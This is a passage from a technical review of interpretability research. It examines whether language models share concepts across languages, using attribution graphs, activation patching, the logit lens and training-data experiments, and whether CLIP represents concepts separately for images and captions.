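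The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by changing features in the original. They hold attention fixed when computing the graph, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an open quotation mark, so the next token had to be the answer. The French version was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which Haiku completes with "grand". The three graphs had much the same structure:

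1. In the first few layers, features at the end of the prompt detect its language. Some of them are active after an opening quotation mark in French, for example.
2. On the word "small", "petit" or "小", early features represent its size. In French, the model also assembles the pieces of "contraire" and activates features that several languages share.
3. In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the end of the prompt, and the model gets from small to large.
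4. Features for saying something large combine with features for the language, and the model outputs a suitable word.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a computation with three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (small) and the language. If the parts are separate, it should be possible to change one and keep the other two. They tried this for each part, with features taken from another prompt:

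| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features inserted | What Haiku then said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Size, on the word for "small" | Heat, from an English prompt about "hot" | An opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | An opposite of "small", in the new language |

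The first swap also made the features for saying "large" less active and left the earlier features unchanged, as the graph predicted.

This is much better evidence than an overlap score. Synonym features from an English prompt led to a French word in the French sentence and a Chinese word in the Chinese one, so the later steps must respond similarly to those features in all three languages.

### How much of the circuit did the swaps test?

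The graphs contained 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Some of the other 17 may have had effects too small to pass the pruning cutoff. Still, Haiku seems to reach the answer with a somewhat different set of features in each language. The counts also exclude features in the groups specific to one language, so 20 out of 27 is not an estimate of how much of the whole circuit is shared.

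The synonym swap also needed unnaturally strong activations. The researchers set the synonym features to about six times their activation on the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed only above about four times that activation. This may be because the antonym features they suppressed were only part of what made Haiku give an opposite. The prompt still contained the word "opposite", and the transcoder may have missed other features that represent it.

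However, the answer changed at about the same strength in every language. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed which capital Haiku named by replacing its features for Texas with features for other places. Features for places that weren't US states had to be stronger than those for California, perhaps because they fitted the circuit less well. If English synonym features fitted the French or Chinese circuit badly, they would probably have needed extra strength there too, but they didn't.

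All of this evidence comes from one question asked in three languages. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of their prompts, and the examples they published were successes. In a review with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath note that other groups have reproduced many of the findings made with attribution graphs. The review describes each graph as an "execution trace" of one prompt, not a general algorithm, so a graph for "small" doesn't show how Haiku finds opposites in general.

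The most important gap was the step from small to large. The antonym features seemed to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, but the method can't show this because it holds attention fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method that can. How strongly one token attends to another depends on a score, which they split into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. A limited set of heads was responsible for the step from small to large. These heads responded to features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt and to features for adjectives on the word "petit".

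When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku became much less likely to predict "grand". Instead, it began to predict "petit" itself and rough synonyms such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). This supports the original account of the French circuit. To show that the languages share this step, researchers would have to find the same attention heads doing the same thing in English and Chinese.

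### The same question in another model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. They had already found that about 200 neurons could almost completely account for how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, so neurons may be a better place to start than most work on sparse autoencoders assumes.

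They asked for the opposites of six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons distinguished one language from the others, mostly in the last layers. Tens of neurons distinguished the word, such as "hot", or the quality it describes, such as temperature, regardless of language. The neurons for words were in the early and middle layers, and those for qualities were only in the middle layers. This agrees well with the graphs for Haiku. Because the result comes from the model's own neurons, it can't be an artifact of a learned dictionary grouping the languages together.

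Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for opposites in general, although the same method had found one for state capitals. Several neurons might represent the operation together. The operation might also depend largely on attention heads, as Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku, in which case a search through neurons could miss it.

### Moving a word from one translation to another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested for sharing between languages without looking for individual features. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their prompts gave Llama 2 7B five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate.

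In one experiment, the first prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and the second asked for "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers took the running total at the end of the first prompt, after one of the model's 32 layers, and copied it to the same place in the second. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer | Answer to the second prompt |
| --- | --- |
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
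| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, Llama produced the Italian for "lemon", which was not the correct answer to either prompt. It therefore determines the output language before it brings in the word to translate. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual recall in which it was reversed.

This result has two possible explanations. Llama might represent the idea of a book separately from the language, or it might represent a German book and have a separate procedure for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each activation is a shared part $z_C$ plus a part for its language, $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

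$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

where $k$ is the number of prompts. The shared part survives and the language parts blur together. If there were no shared part, the average should be a muddle that Llama can't translate.

They inserted this average at the word's position in the French-to-Chinese prompt, which made the correct Chinese word more likely than inserting activations from a single prompt did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23.

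This test has a weakness. One of the five prompts asked for a translation from Chinese, so the average included activations for the Chinese word that Llama then had to produce. A further experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem. They had the model write an English definition of a concept averaged over prompts that were not in English. These definitions were about as close to reference definitions as the ones the model wrote when asked directly, or closer.

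Llama can therefore work with what the languages have in common. It may still represent a concept slightly differently in each language, because averaging would hide small differences. The words were also very simple. Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Shared and separate grammar

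Languages differ in what they require a speaker to express, so a good multilingual model shouldn't share everything between them. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared a task that is nearly identical in English and Chinese with one that is not.

The first task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Susan and Mary are in a bar and Susan hands somebody a drink, the answer is "Mary". Earlier work on the English model GPT-2 found that some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining one. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same arrangement in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, with mostly the same heads in English and Chinese. Head activation frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, compared with 0.48 between the English version and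 an unrelated English task.

They then compared GPT-2 with a Chinese model of the same design and found similar circuits in the two. These models share no neurons or features, so two languages can have similar circuits without sharing any components. The evidence for sharing in BLOOM is that the same attention heads perform the task in both languages. This is only weak evidence about shared concepts, since the task only requires keeping track of which name appeared twice.

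The second task was to continue sentences such as "Now I visit. Yesterday I also". The correct English verb is "visited", but the Chinese verb stays the same. In both languages, Qwen2 0.5B relied on heads that copy the verb. Other heads, which favour past-tense forms, were often active in English but not in Chinese. Removing the last few blocks of neurons lowered the model's accuracy at choosing "visited" over "visit" from 97% to 47%, about the same as guessing. In Chinese, the share of prompts where the right verb was the top answer hardly changed, from 25% to 24%. The Chinese result is less certain than the English one because that share was already low.

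The separate parts here do something that only English needs, so they aren't a failure of abstraction. A model that needed separate parts to represent the same meaning in different languages would be more worrying.

Even a shared head may carry different information in each language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 2B uses similar components across languages, but that the circuits grouped by language when the researchers also distinguished the signals passing between components. Languages with more similar grammar tended to have more similar circuits, though the comparison included only six pairs of languages.

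### Right in English, wrong in Italian

If two languages shared a whole circuit, a model that answers a question correctly in one should also answer it correctly in the other. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, studied questions where this fails. They asked Qwen2.5 7B for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. It correctly answered "Washington" when asked in English, but wrongly answered "Toronto" when asked in Italian.

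Sun and colleagues traced both answers back through the neurons and attention heads. Neurons for the United States and for Washington were active in several languages, but one important head drew on the America neurons in English and the Canada neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the Italian answer became "Washington". They concluded that the model has the knowledge in both languages but fails to retrieve it in one.

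The experiment supports only half of this. It shows that Qwen can get from America to Washington in Italian through neurons it also uses in English. But the researchers supplied the fact that Faris is American by activating those neurons, so the experiment can't show that Qwen could have retrieved that fact in Italian. The name is spelled the same in both languages, which makes it more plausible that it could have. A better test would be to copy only the activations on "Anna Faris" from the English prompt into the Italian one, as Dumas and colleagues did with their words. If Qwen still answered "Toronto", the error would come from what it does with the name afterwards.

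Sun and colleagues also tried to repair the faulty routes by retraining the heads that seemed most responsible. They used 2,000 Japanese examples and tested the model on questions in eight languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Part retrained | English | Japanese | Italian | Hebrew | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
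| Whole model | 12.3 | 22.4 | 18.8 | 7.3 | 15.2 |
| 100 lowest-ranked heads | 26.7 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| 40 highest-ranked heads | 27.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 18.6 |

Training in Japanese improved the other languages too, which suggests that the languages share some of these heads. But retraining the lowest-ranked heads produced about two-thirds of the average gain, so the improvement is weak evidence that Sun and colleagues had found the cause of the errors. The model got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong in English before any retraining, so missing knowledge could explain many of the errors the languages share, even if it doesn't explain the differences between languages.

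Harrasse and colleagues found other parts of a model where its handling of a language can fail. They trained small models on five languages, gave some of them further training in Arabic, Chinese or German, and looked at which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where the model turns shared representations into words of one language. The models also had trouble with Arabic at the start, because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though the tokenizer's training data contained equal amounts of each language. The first layers then had to reassemble the words, and the fragments had weaker connections to the most important groups of features.

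A language can therefore share a model's concepts even if the model is poor at converting its words into those concepts or back. That would explain how swaps can succeed in a model that answers the same question differently in different languages. But Harrasse and colleagues also found weaker groups of features in the middle layers for the languages that did badly, so the problem isn't confined to input and output. Haiku's antonym circuit is a favourable case because it involves a very common word in three languages with plenty of written text. It doesn't show that the model handles a rarer idea in Hebrew or Arabic the same way.

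## Is the shared representation really English?

Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite of "small" with many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. Those features might still represent English. Most language models learn mainly from English text, and a model that turned every prompt into English before working on it would also have the same features active in all three languages. There are three main views of what happens:

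- The pivot view is that the model translates its input into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back.
- The lean view is that the model works with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English than to other languages.
- The default view is that the model works with concepts the languages share, and English is only the easiest language to express them in.

If the pivot view is right, shared features are evidence of translation and not of abstraction.

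### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for English inside Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post. A language model predicts the next token by comparing the running total after its last layer with an output vector for each token it knows. The total has the same length after every layer, so one can do this calculation early:

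$$P_\ell(t)=\frac{e^{\,u_t\cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,u_s\cdot h_\ell}}$$

- $h_\ell$ is the running total after layer $\ell$, rescaled as the model would rescale it after the last layer.
- $u_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
- $P_\ell(t)$ is the probability that $t$ would have if layer $\ell$ were the last.

One prompt gave Llama four French words with Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese word for "fleur" (flower). In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, English was ahead in layers 41–70 and Chinese from layer 71. English also came before Chinese when Llama had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, although that task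 involves no translation.

Wendler and colleagues argued for the lean view, although this looks like evidence for the pivot view. They measured how much of the running total affects the choice of the next token, on a scale where a typical token's own output vector scores 100%. In the middle layers the score was only about 20%. If Llama had produced the word "flower" and gone on from there, the total should have looked much more like an output vector. The rest of the total can hold the context, the target language and whatever else later layers need. They concluded that Llama 2 works in concepts that are biased towards English.

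### Why the lens may favour English

The logit lens can only return tokens, so it represents even a concept that belongs to no language as a word in some language. Suppose the running total has three numbers, one for "flower", one for "Chinese" and one for context that has no direct effect on the next word. The output vector is (2, 0, 0) for the English word and (1, 2, 0) for the Chinese word. A middle layer holds (3, 0, 5), which represents a flower but no language. The English word scores 6 and the Chinese word 3, so the lens gives the English word a probability of 95% when choosing between the two. If later layers raise the number for "Chinese" to 3, the Chinese word scores 9 and its probability rises to 95%.

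In this example, the English word scores higher because its first number is larger. Wendler and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in Llama because it was trained on so much English. But the example also fits the default view, in which the concept is neutral and the output vectors turn it into English most easily, and the logit lens can't distinguish the two descriptions.

Llama 2's vocabulary may add to the effect. It had a single token for only 13% of the Russian words in the study, 43% of the German and 55% of the French. A Russian word's first fragment begins many unrelated words, so its output vector is unlikely to lie close to any one concept. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese words were all single tokens and English still came first in two of the three tasks.

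Layers may also represent the same thing in different ways. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. The tuned lens adds a small conversion for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because this training would also teach it to convert an English intermediate step into the final Chinese word.

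Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied both lenses to the same activations, along with a third method that compares each activation with those typical of each language and picks the closest match. The logit lens showed much more English than the other two methods. The resemblance method isn't neutral either. Like Basirat's classifiers, it may pick up the language of the text even where the concepts are shared. Bayazit and colleagues could not say which method, if any, best reflects what the model does.

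When Bayazit and colleagues had models translate words between languages other than English, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya 23 and the weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. So the training data probably matter, but they could have shaped the output vectors as easily as the concepts.

### Whole sentences and steering

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) moved from single words to whole sentences. They had four larger models write in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared inside the model. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the layers before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". For Mandarin, they found an English equivalent for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B,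 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Some matches in the European languages are uninformative because a word like "water" is the same in Dutch and English.

Schut and colleagues concluded that these models make their main decisions in a space centred on English, but their results fit the pivot view badly. In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while articles and prepositions seldom did. A model that translated a finished English sentence should have produced those in English too.

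Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. They made a steering vector for each topic from sentences in one language, added it while the model wrote in another, and counted how often the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked better than vectors from other languages, including the language the model was writing in. They argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

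That follows only if the vectors from each language are equally good estimates of the topic. The dataset had ten sentences per word and language, and a model that knows English best probably represents English sentences with the least noise. The English vector could then be the best estimate of a direction that isn't specific to any language. Averaging the vectors from several other languages would test this, because it should cancel some of the noise. If the average worked as well as the English vector, the advantage of English would be weak evidence about the space itself.

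Another of their experiments supports a shared representation. They gave a model the same question about a capital city in English and in another language, such as Dutch, and mixed the two sets of activations in different proportions. The model stayed about as accurate as it was in each language separately, and the mixture mainly affected which language it answered in. It tended to answer in English, which fits the lean view and the default view equally well.

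*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) instead cites similarity as a sign of a reasoning pathway centred on English. It reports that languages with plenty of training text are more similar to English inside the model than other languages are. But similarity is symmetric. If French and English share a space, English is as close to French as French is to English, so their similarity doesn't show which is at the centre.

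### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues examined this question in Haiku without the logit lens. In their graphs for the antonym prompts, the shared features for producing a word that means "large" often had stronger direct connections to "large" or "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depended more on an extra step through features for expressing a particular meaning in a particular language.

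The features for an English quotation mark promoted the English word "large" mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that would have made it less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. Their direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English was weak and mixed. A French prompt, by contrast, has to activate French. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features and that English is its default output.

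This is the best evidence for the default view, although it comes mainly from one question asked in three languages. It would also explain the logit-lens results. If shared features connect most directly to English words, decoding a middle layer tends to produce English even when the same features are active for French and Chinese.

### Models trained without English

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether a shared representation needs English at all. They trained small models on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest divided evenly between French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They trained another model only on those four languages, in equal parts. They then calculated how evenly each transcoder feature's activity was spread across the languages.

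In the 12-layer models, features were fairly language-specific in the early layers, shared most evenly across languages in the middle, and more language-specific again near the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with the most sharing in layers 5 and 6. It can't have been translating into English, so the pivot view is wrong as a general explanation of why languages share features.

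This test doesn't rule out the view that the shared representation leans towards English. A feature can be active in every language and still lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and the measure of evenness would not detect that. English was also the only language that ever dominated the training text, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on 90% Chinese would lean towards Chinese. The models were very small, with at most 177 million parameters, though Harrasse and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a Llama model with a billion parameters.

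They did find some signs of a special role for English. A language that dominated the training text had fewer features active on a large share of its tokens, as one would expect if the model needs few features to mark its default language. They also report that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. That figure is hard to interpret because a feature counted as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activated it were in that language, and hardly any feature could meet this condition for two languages at once.

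### When does the model settle on a language?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, asked when a model fixes its output language and when it brings in the content. They collected texts that a model translates well between some languages, such as from Hindi to English, but badly between others, such as from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the running total at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time, then did the same with totals from successful prompts about a different text. If both copies have the same effect, that effect can't come from the text's content.

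In Gemma 3 4B, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, copies from prompts that asked for English switched most outputs to English, whether they came from the right text or the wrong one. In both cases, a score for similarity to the correct English translation rose by 28.5 points. At layer 17, the score rose more with the right text (36.1 points) than with the wrong one (31.8). A similar gap appeared in a multiple-choice reading test, where accuracy with copies from the right text rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, but stayed near chance with copies from the wrong text.

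When the successful prompt asked for another language, such as Chinese or Russian, the copy usually had no effect on the output language until layers 22–24. Even then it often changed fewer than half of the outputs. Two other models had the same order:

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Other target languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
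| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe the early signal as an English default. The copying experiments alone don't establish this, because the copies that produced English came from prompts that asked for English. The logit lens adds some support. On prompts that asked Gemma to translate English into Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words rose to 47% of the probability at layer 22, then fell to 3%, although the English source text may have contributed to the rise. Qian and Scherrer also note that other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet seem to behave like English here, so "English" may be too narrow a name for the default.

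The results favour the default view, because the signal for English can be moved without moving the content, and other languages need further steps. They don't show that Gemma selects English before it processes the content. Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token of the prompt, and the model may have processed the content much earlier, at other tokens.

Their work also shows a weakness in the evidence from dictionary features. At layer 16, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that switched Gemma to English. Steering with the features they had identified for each language didn't switch Gemma at all. A study that counts shared dictionary features could therefore find plenty of sharing but miss a lean towards English.

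### Concepts that English lacks

The strict pivot view is hard to defend, but the lean and default views are still difficult to tell apart. Most of the evidence that concepts lie close to English comes from comparing them with output words. The two views would differ in practice if the lean distorted what the model represents. Concepts without an English word would be a good way to test for that.

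In Korean, a man calls his older brother "hyung" and a woman calls hers "oppa". If a model translated both into "brother", it would lose the difference unless it stored the speaker's sex separately. If its concepts leaned towards English, it might keep the two apart but represent them as more alike than a Korean speaker would. If English were only the default output, the difference should be intact in the middle layers and become hard to express only when the model has to write in English. A logit lens that returned "brother" for both words would not show which of these is true, because the difference could lie in the large part of the running total that has little effect on the next token.

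In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) studied Korean emotion words, 19 of which have no single-word English equivalent. They measured how close each word was to its nearest English neighbour in models trained on Korean and English. In 94% of the 4,000 variants of the comparison, the words without an equivalent were further from their nearest English neighbour than the other words. English words that Korean lacks showed the same pattern in 97% of variants. These models therefore don't simply merge a Korean word with the nearest English one.

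Jung and colleagues mostly used the first and last layers, where languages share least anyway. They also chose bilingual models, which may lean towards English less than Llama 2 does. They cite other work in which models trained mainly on English responded poorly to situations involving such Korean emotions. Either a lean towards English or a shortage of Korean training text could cause this.

A more direct test would use the method of Dumas and colleagues, who moved concepts from one translation prompt to another. One could insert the middle-layer activations for "oppa" into a different Korean prompt and see whether the model still produces "oppa" or no longer distinguishes it from "hyung". Comparing models trained on mostly English, mostly Korean and an even mixture would then show whether any loss of this distinction depends on the share of English in the training data.

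## Does CLIP hold one feature per concept, or one for images and one for text?

The neurons from the 2021 study are all in CLIP's image network, so the words they respond to are words that appear in pictures. The study therefore doesn't show whether a photograph of a dog activates the same feature as the caption "a dog", which goes through the text network. The two networks share no neurons, so researchers have looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers that the networks produce and that CLIP compares directly.

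The embeddings of a picture and its caption seem to share one part, which CLIP uses to match them, and differ in another. Whether that counts as one feature or two depends a good deal on how researchers decompose the embeddings.

### The modality gap

Image embeddings occupy one region of the space and caption embeddings another, so a photograph and its caption do not have nearly the same embedding. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that the embeddings of two pictures, or of two captions, are on average more alike than those of a picture and a caption. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, list several proposed causes, including mismatched pairs in the training data and the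 way each network maps its outputs into a narrow cone.

CLIP's training does little to close the gap, because it only compares pictures with captions and never pictures with each other. Here is an invented example with three numbers, which stand for dog, boat and the kind of input:

| Input | Embedding |
| --- | --- |
| Photograph of a dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Photograph of a boat | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
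| Caption "a dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |
| Caption "a boat" | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |

Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives the similarity. The dog photograph scores 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the other, so CLIP picks the right caption. But the dog photograph scores higher with the boat photograph, at 0.36, than with its own caption. The third number lowers every score between a picture and a caption by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which caption ranks first.

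### The split dictionary

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. For each dictionary feature they calculated a modality score:

$$m_i=\frac{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}}}{\bar f_i^{\,\text{image}}+\bar f_i^{\,\text{text}}}$$

The score compares the average activation of feature $i$ on pictures with its average activation on captions. A feature active only on pictures scores 1, one active only on captions scores 0, and one equally active on both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, and almost all the features with the highest average activation were at one extreme or the other. Researchers call this a split dictionary.

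The result was consistent across five training runs. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 512 accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and these were nearly the same in every run. The other features varied a lot between runs.

However, how split a dictionary looks depends on the measure used. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, call a dictionary fully split if no feature is ever active on both pictures and captions. A standard autoencoder that they trained on CLIP's embeddings of COCO was far from fully split. On 10,000 test pairs, 5,364 of its 8,192 features were active on at least one picture and at least one caption. That count includes any feature active on thousands of pictures and a single caption, even though such a feature can have a modality score close to 1.

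Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, used a similar score to sort CLIP's features into three groups:

- Visual features are active mainly on pictures. One responded to repetitive patterns and another to objects that are partly ocean blue, which captions seldom mention.
- Linguistic features are active mainly on captions. One responded to affectionate couples and another to strong emotion, such as "most terrifying thing I have ever seen".
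- Joint features are active on both. One responded to people exercising or working and another to outdoor scenery.

Yan and colleagues reported that most features were joint, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the split, because they put the cutoffs one standard deviation above and below the average score. On any bell-shaped distribution, that rule places about 68% of features in the joint group, whatever the average is. The groups also differ only by degree. The pictures that most activated the feature for affectionate couples mostly showed couples or people in red.

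A joint feature also isn't necessarily shared in the sense used so far, because the modality score doesn't measure meaning. The feature could be active on pictures of one thing and captions about another.

### The same concept in different directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that dictionaries split because CLIP represents a concept in one direction for pictures and another for captions. To test this, they trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings, so that neither had to fit both.

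They then had to find out which image feature corresponded to which caption feature without looking at the directions they wanted to compare. They used the correlation between the features' activations on matching pictures and captions:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\sum_n \big(f_i(x_n)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(y_n)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_n \big(f_i(x_n)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n \big(g_j(y_n)-\bar g_j\big)^2}}$$

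- $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the embeddings of the $n$th picture and its caption.
- $f_i$ is the activation of image feature $i$, and $g_j$ is the activation of caption feature $j$.
- The bars denote averages over all pairs.

The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Once they had a likely match, Lee and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the two features' directions, $a_i$ and $b_j$:

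$$d_{ij}=1-\frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

This is 0 for identical directions, 1 for directions at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

In one example, an image feature and a caption feature both respond to baseball. Their correlation is 0.67, so they tend to be active on the same image-caption pairs. Their cosine distance is 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair of features for policemen has a correlation of 0.63 and a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Two random directions in 512 dimensions would almost always be within ten degrees of a right angle, so the two baseball directions are clearly related but far from identical.

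Some of this distance could be noise, since two autoencoders never learn exactly the same directions even from the same data. Lee and colleagues measured the noise by training two autoencoders for each modality. The table gives average distances between features with a correlation of at least 0.6:

| Features compared | Average cosine distance |
| --- | --- |
| Two image autoencoders | 0.17 |
| Two caption autoencoders | 0.17 |
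| Image and caption autoencoders | 0.56 |
| Image and caption autoencoders, most stable 5% of features | 0.27 |

The difference between 0.17 and 0.56 is good evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. But the effect looks smaller in the last row, which covers only the few pairs in which both features barely changed between training runs. The two features in each of these pairs have much closer directions. Noise may inflate the distance for the other features. Or the stable features may represent common concepts, which Lee and colleagues suggest CLIP's training aligns more closely.

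The two features may also represent slightly different things, since their correlation is only 0.67. Photographs of baseball usually contain grass and uniforms, which a caption needn't mention, and a feature trained only to reconstruct image embeddings can represent them too. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this with COCO's human labels. For each of 65 kinds of object, they picked the image feature and the caption feature that best detected it, without using the correlation. The average distance between the two features was 0.51. This confirms the main result, but the best image feature for "dog" may still partly represent grass.

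They also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in pictures and captions. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out most of what the picture shows, so the embeddings would differ even if every concept had a single direction. In the example with the dog and the boat, the gap comes entirely from the third number, and "dog" can have the same direction in pictures and captions.

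### Is the split in CLIP or in the autoencoder?

An autoencoder could represent the dog photograph in that example with a joint dog feature at 0.8 and a general picture feature at 0.6, or with a single feature for dog photographs at 1. The usual sparsity penalty is 1.4λ for the first and 1λ for the second, and the same is true of the caption. With enough units, training will therefore favour separate features for photographs of dogs and captions about dogs, even though both embeddings have the same value for "dog".

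Papadimitriou and colleagues describe another way the autoencoder can cause a split. They tested how well each feature's direction distinguishes pictures from captions. Most features were active on only one of the two, but many of the directions did hardly better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. This is probably because their autoencoder keeps only the highest activations and sets the rest to zero. If pictures score slightly higher than captions along some direction, the feature may be kept for pictures and set to zero for captions.

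In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried an autoencoder that selects its features one at a time. It finds the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on what remains. On CLIP's embeddings of COCO, this produced many more features with intermediate modality scores than standard autoencoders did. Costa and colleagues suggest that the remainders are more alike once the autoencoder has accounted for what is specific to pictures or captions. In the example, subtracting the third number leaves (0.8, 0, 0) for both the dog photograph and its caption.

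Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small reward to this method for giving a picture and its caption similar activations. They first tested it on artificial data whose true features they knew. When each shared concept had a single direction, the autoencoder recovered the true pattern of activity with an accuracy of 0.29 without the reward and 0.52 with it. When shared concepts had different directions in the two modalities, both versions scored about 0.82. So an autoencoder can miss joint features that exist, and adding a small reward for finding them doesn't seem to produce false ones.

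Dhimoïla and colleagues then used the method on six models, including two sizes of CLIP, and deleted every feature that was active on only one modality. This nearly closed the modality gap. Five of the models lost 0.02 or less on the paper's measure of how well they match pictures with captions, while the smaller CLIP lost 0.125. This is the best evidence that the matching depends mainly on joint features, because it comes from an intervention. An important limit is that the test used the autoencoder's reconstructions, so it can't detect anything the autoencoder missed.

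Papadimitriou and colleagues give a different account, in which features that are each active on one modality do the matching in pairs. Apart from reconstruction error, the similarity of a picture $x$ and a caption $y$ is a sum over pairs of features:

$$x\cdot y\;\approx\;\sum_i\sum_j f_i(x)\,f_j(y)\;d_i\cdot d_j$$

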